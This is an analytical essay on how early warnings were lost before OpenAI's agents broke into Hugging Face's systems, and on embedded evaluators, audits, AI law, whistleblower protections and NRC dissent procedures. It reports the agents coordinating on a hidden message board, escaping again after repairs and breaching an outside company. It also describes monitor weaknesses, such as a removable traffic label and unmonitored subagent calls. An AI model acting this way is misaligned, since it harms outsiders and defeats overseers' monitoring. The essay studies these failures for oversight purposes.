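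| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the breach | Informed Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the June alert.

OpenAI does not say which team saw the agents in May, whom that team told, or whether anyone thought the behaviour was dangerous. It also does not say why the on-call staff advised letting the June test continue. They may have had a sensible reason. The test measured how well models could break into computer systems, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, so the staff would have expected some suspicious activity. But they had also found agents cooperating and moving through the company's own network, which nobody had intended.

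The restart on 7 July is easier to understand. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about, and the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know what responders had discovered on 27 June. According to OpenAI, the existence of the agents' message board and the significance of their communication "were not apparent" to those leaders. As far as they knew, they were dealing with a break-in at a server. Had they known that the agents were sharing what they learned, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would find a way around the repairs. By the end of 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

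OpenAI says this kind of behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take specialists from several teams. Judging Curveball also took specialists from several teams at the CIA.

### What OpenAI says it missed

In the technical report, OpenAI says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, published the same day, it says that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a fault. OpenAI does not list the signals, though it mentions the May sighting in the same sentence of the post. It also does not say that an earlier response would have prevented the breach, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI's statements.

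The post omits the June alert and the advice not to stop the test. Readers of the post alone would learn that an unnamed team had noticed something in May. The full report shows that responders understood part of the problem two weeks before the breach. OpenAI linked to the report from the post, so it was not hiding the alert. But whoever prepared the short version left out an awkward part of the long one, as happened with the American white paper on Iraq.

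OpenAI is more definite about what monitoring would have done. Before the breach, its automated monitors read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

That estimate may overstate how well the monitors available at the time would have worked, because OpenAI has since used lessons from the breach to improve its detection of this behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and when an alert reached them on 27 June, they investigated it and let the test continue. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, which makes pausing the default after a severe alarm, addresses that kind of decision better than improved monitoring could.

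Such a rule can make sense even if most alarms are false. Suppose a breach would do 200 times as much damage as pausing a test for a day, and a pause would prevent it. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 1 in 200, or 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but someone who asks whether a test *must* stop will probably want evidence of a much higher chance. The company also bears the burden of a pause, while much of the damage from a breach falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

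In August OpenAI was also drafting a protocol for misbehaving models. It is meant to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. It covers behaviour that employees notice as well as automated alerts. With such a protocol, the team that saw the agents in May would have known whom to tell, and someone would have had to approve the restart in July.

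### The employees' emails

The protocol would have been less useful to the two employees who emailed executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported on 29 September that the two had worried about inadequate monitoring of the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security procedures afterwards.

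As far as the published account shows, the two employees complained about a gap in monitoring and had not seen a model misbehave. A rule that depends on a model's behaviour does not apply to such a complaint until a model misbehaves.

The executives did reply to the employees, although the newspaper says the employees were ignored. The reply was about the schedule and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough. If the executives had argued that the existing monitors were adequate, or that the risk was too small to justify a delay, the employees could have disputed the argument. The employees seem to have been right about the gap in monitoring, since OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests that led to the breach, but it is unclear whether they had those tests in mind.

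*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's article, includes OpenAI's response. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged that it needs to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. The slowdown came after the breach, so it does not explain the executives' earlier reply.

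OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, sets out how to escalate a concern, allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. But the two employees had already reached the executives. They lacked a rule that required an answer to the concern itself or sent it to someone less worried about the release date. According to the Chinese summary, employees said that everyday security decisions fell mainly to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. It is unclear whether the board's safety committee heard about the emails before the breach.

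### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

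A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking information about a new model design to the press. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on dealing with METR, which OpenAI was still working out during the investigation. Balesni had been discussing industry-wide commitments with other companies, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They said that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

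*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The statement, quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons for the dismissals or connect them to METR or the breach.

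Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. His account and the company's could both be true if he shared something with METR that a rule forbade, because OpenAI could then honestly say that it dismissed him for mishandling information. The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules in force that summer to decide who is right. The former employees also mention a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and say that OpenAI never raised it with them.

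No published account suggests that any of the three wrote the emails to executives or was on the team that saw the agents in May, so we can learn little from their dismissal about why the earlier warnings failed. In the letter, they say that until the dismissals OpenAI's staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They had no reason to flatter the company, but they were also defending the culture they had worked in. If they are right, fear probably didn't keep the May sighting from the leaders who needed to know about it.

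Fear could still become a problem. The former employees wrote that their colleagues were now afraid to speak and work as they had before. The former employees are not neutral, but a dismissal can make staff more careful about what they share even if they do not know the reason for it. In the letter, they asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear written rules would help staff avoid violations and make violations easier for OpenAI to prove.

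The other main concern in the letter was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access. In November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the company's pilot scheme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised, though this does not show that the dismissals were the reason.

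### How closely the case matches Iraq

The closest match with Iraq is at the third stage, where doubts stay with the people who have them. Responders at OpenAI knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders handling the incident of 5 July did not. The doubts about Curveball likewise stayed inside the CIA. People at OpenAI may not have hidden anything, since an on-call team that considers a matter closed has little reason to brief its superiors.

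This also led to a failure at the first stage. The leaders who allowed the tests to restart apparently never considered that the agents might escape again after the repairs, because they did not know the fact that would have suggested it. The British and American agencies also failed to examine the possibility that Iraq had disarmed, but they had less excuse because they had the inspectors' findings.

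The employees' emails belong to the fourth stage. They reached people who could have acted on them but put the timetable first. The CIA was also preoccupied with the date of Powell's speech when it asked about Curveball. Blair handled the warning that war would increase terrorism better, because he at least argued that the alternative was worse.

The June alert belongs to the fourth stage if the on-call staff could stop the test themselves. If they could only advise someone else, the warning may have been lost at the third. Either way, no one reconsidered whether the tests were safe despite a known signal, just as the JIC did not reconsider whether Iraq had weapons when the inspectors' searches found none. Neither organisation seems to have had a rule requiring it to do so.

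The May sighting cannot be assigned to any one stage. If the team thought it was harmless, nobody had formed a warning. If the team was worried but told nobody who could act, the warning was lost at the third stage. If a manager heard the warning and did nothing, it was lost at the fourth.

There is no evidence that caveats were dropped at the second stage, as text moved up to executives. But detecting this would require comparing what staff wrote with what executives received, much as the Senate committee compared successive papers on Iraq.

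The comparison with Iraq is weaker in other respects. Leaders in London and Washington were committed to a single course, whereas the pressure on OpenAI's staff in June is harder to identify. The executives' emails were about release dates, but the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A deadline may have shaped the company's general approach to monitoring without affecting the on-call staff's advice.

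Acting on the warning would also have been much less disruptive than calling off an invasion. On 19 July OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. It could presumably have done the same on 27 June and restarted the tests once someone had found out what the agents were doing.

The June decision to let the test continue may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff receive, or how many they rightly dismiss. If they see hundreds a month, letting one test continue would have been an ordinary judgement. But the responders had already traced this alert to agents moving through the network, so they knew more than they would have from the alert alone.

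OpenAI was quicker than the intelligence agencies to admit a mistake. Five weeks after disclosing the breach, it published a detailed account that included the advice not to stop the test. Two years after the invasion, the CIA's weapons centre had still not published a reassessment of Iraq's biological programme. OpenAI's three dismissals may resemble the way that centre forced out two analysts, but an official commission examined the analysts' cases, and nobody with similar access has reached a conclusion about OpenAI's.

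The Iraq inquiries had secret papers and witnesses, whereas OpenAI chose what to publish about its own decisions, and this difference affects the whole comparison. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signals. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company also limited the outside researchers' study of the agents to 26 June through 13 July. That excluded the May sighting. The New York Times saw some emails, but it could not compel executives to explain them.

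State prosecutors may learn more. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week it published its report, and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. The most useful documents would be the May team's messages, the on-call staff's notes from 27 June and the executives' full replies to the two employees.

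## Outside assessors and legal duties on AI developers

Outside assessors can investigate before harm happens, whereas prosecutors usually demand documents afterwards. Assessors can also sometimes deliver an estimate that insiders can't, because the executives who receive it don't control the assessors' pay or promotions. The UN's nuclear inspectors had this independence in the winter before the Iraq war, and they were right about both the aluminium tubes and the Niger documents. But nobody in Washington had to respond to their findings, and the invasion went ahead.

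Until 2026, outside testers mostly reached AI models through an API, a remote connection for sending a model requests and receiving its replies. They could learn what a model could do, but not how well the company monitored it or how staff responded to alarms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI policy institute GovAI, argues for giving independent evaluators roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices.

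### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In March 2026 METR sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks. The tester acted as a red team in the AI sense, trying to defeat part of the system that monitors agents working inside the company. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the tester could remove the label by changing one setting. A separate bug, which Anthropic fixed within a day, left agents' calls to subordinate agents unmonitored.

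METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good argument for having assessors work on site. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account of the exercise did not mention testing whether staff review alarms properly and in time. At OpenAI on 27 June, staff reviewed an alarm and let the test continue.

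The second embedded assessment followed from that decision. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back when the first data proved inadequate. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits.

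Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. They also could not run the model most involved in the attack. According to The Decoder, METR had published a list a few weeks earlier of what such an investigation needs, including interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved.

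The investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done, but not why the warnings in May and June had failed to stop them. An Iraq inquiry with the same remit would have examined the informant Curveball but not the CIA.

In October METR published the results of a third exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. METR reported that they found several new weaknesses.

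### The chief executives' promises

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors and could publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

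Anthropic began giving a six-member METR team this access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team's freedom depends on what counts as sensitive. Amodei's proposal would let a company remove commercially sensitive material, among other things, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and a finding that a model is too dangerous to sell is both commercially sensitive and unfavourable.

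The terms are still better than some METR accepted earlier in the year. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that the company's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary.

### Matching the terms to the faults over Iraq

An evaluator's contract determines whether an unwelcome finding can get out of the building. Most of the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend would address a fault that the Iraq inquiries documented:

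| Term | Recommendation | Fault over Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as the company's own risk assessors, with a reason for any refusal | Brian Jones's team could not read the report that overruled its objections |
| Timing | Continuous, with a closer look after serious incidents | Nobody reassessed Iraq's weapons when inspectors found none |
| Editorial control | The evaluators decide what to publish, at least every quarter | Drafters removed caveats from the American white paper |
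| Redaction | Sensitive information only; evaluators state whether a cut affects their conclusions | Readers of the British dossier could not tell that it omitted warnings |
| Escalation | A named senior employee oversees the response; serious or unresolved concerns go to the board | Doubts about Curveball did not reach Colin Powell |

The access rule would not have been enough for Jones, because the Secret Intelligence Service had a reason for refusing. An embedded evaluator can at least publish that the company refused a request, and readers can then trust the conclusions less. The investigators at OpenAI did this when they listed what they could not see.

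A recent case shows why outsiders should compare a company's public and private reports. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In it, the company gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

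Anthropic's public sentence accurately summarized its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, as the white paper's drafters did when they deleted "we judge". METR noticed the omission because it had both texts. It could not publish all the evidence, so outsiders still have to take much of its correction on trust.

METR has tried to make such gaps visible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The companies had no approval rights over the report. Readers learn much more from such a disclosure than from a blacked-out line, which looks the same whether it covers a password or a damning result.

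Escalation is the least developed part of the scheme. METR's public report on its March visit describes no agreed procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a fault. Anthropic fixed one bug quickly, but a company will find it much harder to accept a recommendation to delay a launch. The GovAI researchers want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and why they are declining the rest. The majority behind the 2002 estimate did not have to give the dissenters such a reply. The researchers do not say how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board. They would send the worst unresolved cases to a government body, but admit that companies may not agree to this while the arrangement is voluntary.

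### Independent audits and who pays for them

Unlike embedded assessors, auditors check a company's claims and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors should examine whole companies, including their governance, security and internal use of models. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more private information and look at risks across the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either of the top two levels.

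The researchers recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and the second, in the near term, for those closest to the state of the art. They also want each finding to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true. Under that rule, the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment of September 2002 might have expired when inspectors returned to Iraq that November and could check its claims. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so they have both an interest in the demand for audits and experience of doing them.

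In most industries the company under audit pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that would lose next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job with a company they audited. They also want standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee auditors, like the one for auditors of American listed companies.

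Anthropic has both a paid and an unpaid evaluator. In September it hired the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing this one, but the people who run its evaluation business will want to keep the contract. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI.

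METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its usual policy. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Taking no fee removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do this work, and a company could end a voluntary arrangement after an embarrassing report. Pooled funding would not solve this problem unless a law also gave evaluators a right of access.

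### What the law requires in December 2026

Governments have started to require outside scrutiny of AI developers, but most of the rules let the company control it. Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest, requiring an independent audit every year.

| Rule | Who is covered | What it requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU; the code covers those that sign it | Independent outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
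| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework that explains how the company uses third parties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A published framework; reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
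| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit of compliance | Every year |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | An internal safety team and outside auditors | By 31 December 2026; voluntary |

The European code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and fail to find one. The second exception could matter a good deal, since few organisations can do the work. Signatories must also make someone responsible for assuring the board that they handle risk adequately, and they must let staff challenge decisions about risk. A company that breaks the act itself risks a fine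 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it does not require an audit. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company must therefore report to the state even if it keeps its most dangerous model in-house, although it writes both the assessment and the summary itself. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law counts as large.

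The Illinois auditor must check whether a developer has met the requirements of the law's main section. The audit's timing is a weakness, because a fault that appears at a random time will exist for six months on average before an annual audit, or about six weeks before a quarterly one. The law's text dates from 2026, so no developer can have completed a full year under it.

Under the White House deadlines, the six companies will have to choose auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are settled. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, while the standards are due by 31 January 2027. A company could meet the hiring deadline with a narrow contract, and the accord creates no legal duty to renew it.

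### Whistleblowing as a route to decision-makers

Auditors may never meet the employee who knows most about a problem. Whistleblower laws can help that employee reach someone with the power to act, and California's SB 53 gives employees a way to get their concerns to the board as well as to the state.

A large developer must give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously. Each month it must tell the person who made the report the status of the investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

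If the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had used such a channel, the directors should have received both the warning and the reply about release dates. But an email to an executive does not enter the channel automatically. A quarter is also a long time to wait, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after staff first saw them on the message board.

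The protections differ in whom they cover and what those people must believe:

| Law or bill | Who is protected | What they must have good reason to believe |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | That the developer poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act |
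| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | That the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law, including the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill, as introduced in 2025 | Employees and contractors | That there is a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

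California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. An employee does not have to prove that the disaster will happen, but someone who has noticed only a gap in monitoring might struggle to connect it to harm on that scale.

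An employee can more easily show that the company broke its own published framework. That violates the act, so the employee doesn't have to show any danger. The more precisely a developer describes its monitoring in public, the better it protects staff who notice that the monitoring falls short. This also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

Under SB 53, once an employee suing over retaliation shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, but only if the person had made a protected report. Employees whom SB 53 does not cover must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but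 not of every danger. Embedded evaluators are not the developer's employees, so their protection has to come from their contracts.

The threshold is lower in Europe because the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and requires no minimum harm. The European Commission's AI Office also opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people report anonymously and exchange messages with officials. A tester in San Francisco can use the tool, but European law may do little to help if an American employer then fires them.

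The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps in California's law. It would protect contractors and let people take their concerns to members of Congress as well as to regulators and their own managers. It would not require the company to tell its board anything, so it would complement California's quarterly reports rather than replace them.

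### Captured auditors, leaked secrets and box-ticking

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

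The objection is right about authority, but its claim that METR cannot be independent is harder to reconcile with METR's published work. In May 2026, while it depended on Anthropic for access, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and published the unwelcome finding that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions. METR also found that the argument overlooked one way in which AI research could speed up substantially.

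Social ties could still do harm without either side noticing. Evaluators who share a research centre with AI developers may also share their assumptions about which dangers are realistic, much as American and British analysts shared the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The usual safeguards, rotating evaluators and having off-site colleagues review their findings, guard against evaluators growing too friendly with their hosts. To counter shared assumptions, a developer would do better to use evaluators with different backgrounds. Anthropic has started to do this by also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to Hugging Face.

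Developers object that evaluators could leak secrets. An evaluator on site may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment, and a court could order the evaluator's organisation to hand over its notes. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

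These risks are a reason to have evaluators work on site, using company laptops and taking no copies away. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who has to wait before joining a competitor may be less of a threat than an employee who can leave for one immediately. The Secret Intelligence Service had a stronger case for keeping intelligence from Jones's team than AI developers have for keeping information from evaluators, and the investigators did not accept it.

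The objection that compliance will replace judgement applies most to the annual audits. An auditor checking compliance in May could have recorded that Anthropic had a risk policy and had published a risk report, and would have had no reason to ask whether the survey supported the conclusion. Even Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own tests and to change the scope when they find something unexpected. A regulator will find this harder to enforce than a checklist.

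A fixed list is still useful because, without one, a company can choose each year what an outsider examines, as OpenAI did when it limited the Hugging Face investigation. A contract could set a minimum scope that the company cannot narrow and also reserve part of the evaluators' time for questions the company did not choose.

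## How regulators can protect dissent among their own staff

An auditor who finds a serious fault at an AI company may report it to a government body, but an unwelcome estimate can get lost there as easily as at the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has two detailed procedures for staff who think it is making a mistake, and it has repeatedly surveyed its staff about those procedures.

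### Objecting to a draft

The first procedure applies before anyone signs a document. Drafts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) go through "concurrence", in which each person responsible for part of the text records their agreement. *NRC Non-Concurrence Process* (2020) allows authors, contributors, reviewers and anyone else on the concurrence list to refuse to agree. They should talk to their supervisor first. If that fails, they fill in a form with their reasons and preferred changes.

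A coordinator and the objector then agree on a summary of the objection, which makes it harder for managers to answer a weaker version of it. If the objector has asked for a written answer, the coordinator drafts one with enough detail for an independent reader to follow the reasoning. The manager one level above the person signing the document must approve the answer. Everyone who had already agreed to the draft document receives the completed form and may withdraw their agreement.

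The signer normally has to wait for all this to finish before signing. Signing early is allowed only in rare cases, and the signer must first consult the director of the office that runs the procedure. If the document goes to the agency's executive director or to the commissioners who head the agency, the form must go with it.

Such a rule would have helped in December 2002, when the CIA sent the White House an analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration without the objections of two other departments. But the signer of an NRC document decides whether its text mentions the objection. A commissioner could overlook an objection that appears only in an enclosure, just as a reader of the American estimate on Iraq could overlook a dissent on page 84.

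### Challenging a settled position

Employees and contractors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file a Differing Professional Opinion to dispute a position the agency has adopted. Under the *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), a panel, normally of three people, reviews the opinion. The filer can propose panel members, and the panel should normally include one of them. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office. Members should have no authority over the filer and, where possible, should not have helped form the disputed position. They should also ignore the filer's qualifications and possible motives.

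The panel's conclusions are not binding. The head of the office that issued the disputed document usually decides, and may therefore have to admit a mistake by their own staff. The office head must explain the decision to the filer in writing. Employees can appeal to the executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them, but contractors cannot. The filer keeps the right to go to the inspector general or Congress.

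When the case closes, the NRC posts the outcome on an internal website for its staff. The filer can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without their name, but managers decide what to release.

The NRC sets these targets, in business days:

| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Screen the filing | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Appoint a panel | 10 |
| Panel reports | 75 |
| Manager decides | 30 |
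| **Total** | **135** |
| Filer appeals | 15 |
| Appeal decision | 77 |

A case that goes to appeal can therefore take 227 business days, or more than ten months, without missing a target. That is too slow for AI, where major model releases are roughly 110 days apart by the estimate that Gomez and colleagues cited. Even the first decision can take about 190 calendar days, so an AI regulator with the same timetable would often answer an objection to one model after the developer had released the next. The NRC does let officials act immediately on a filing that seems urgent for public safety. Its non-concurrence process would suit AI better because it follows the schedule of the document in dispute.

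Either procedure would have required the CIA to answer the objections about the aluminium tubes, but neither helps when nobody holds the dissenting view.

### What happened to the people who objected

Staff rarely use the procedures. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission chart shows at most 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, put the number of Differing Professional Opinions at under a dozen a year (Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). The agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year. Its staff may settle most disagreements in conversation, or they may be afraid to file.

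There is evidence that staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have been afraid to dissent. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains a study of reprisals by the agency's enforcement office, with some figures blacked out. In a 1994 survey, only 25% of respondents thought the climate favoured using the Differing Professional Opinion process, and some called filing "suicidal to your career". The share of employees who thought it safe to speak up at the NRC later rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, although most of that gain came before 2009.

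In the 2015 survey, about a third of employees believed that using either procedure harmed a person's career, and about half did not know. Around 15% said they would not use the procedures, and 82% of that group gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. So fear would have kept roughly 12% of the staff from formally objecting.

People who had filed objections reported worse experiences. In a survey covered by Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of them said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

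These percentages come from very few people. The NRC blacked out some of the filers' answers in the 2018 release, saying it was protecting their anonymity, but Lochbaum obtained an uncensored page. He worked out from the percentages that about nine people who had filed Differing Professional Opinions answered the 2013 survey. Every filer who answered in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but there could have been only one.

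Proving that a manager punished someone for objecting is also hard. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general checked claims that managers had lowered the ratings of people who filed non-concurrences. Several people's scores had fallen in the next rating period, but the inspector general could not establish that their objections were the cause. Formal complaints were rare, with about five reports of reprisal in three years. The enforcement office concluded that the data did not show reprisal to be pervasive, but that the perception of it could still keep people quiet.

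### Whether the objections changed anything

The NRC's records show much less about whether dissent corrected mistakes. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. Data from the tracking systems confirmed the complaints about delay, but there was no data to check the others, such as doubts about reviewers' objectivity.

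People who filed objections worried mainly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases worried about how long they took. Many interviewees also agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer. That is a fair reason for an employer to keep them, but the public relies on the NRC to make the right safety decisions, and answering an objector does not show that it has.

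Harrison recommended matching the effort spent on an objection to its importance. The NRC has since allowed smaller panels, let deputies decide cases and set up a pool of experts to assess new filings. These changes save time on minor or repeated complaints, but they also give managers more discretion, and a manager who finds an objection awkward has a reason to treat it as minor. Harrison also recommended someone like an ombudsman to resolve conflicts and find out why people had bad experiences, but the 2023 directive assigns no duties to one.

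The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 workshop where former commissioners, senior leaders and staff were still discussing both procedures. The NRC is now carrying out a much larger overhaul under an executive order, covering 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect on safety, and asked for all the non-concurrences staff had filed. The committee could ask for them only because the objections were in writing, so an objection that managers ignore may still inform someone outside the agency.

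### Drug reviewers and diplomats

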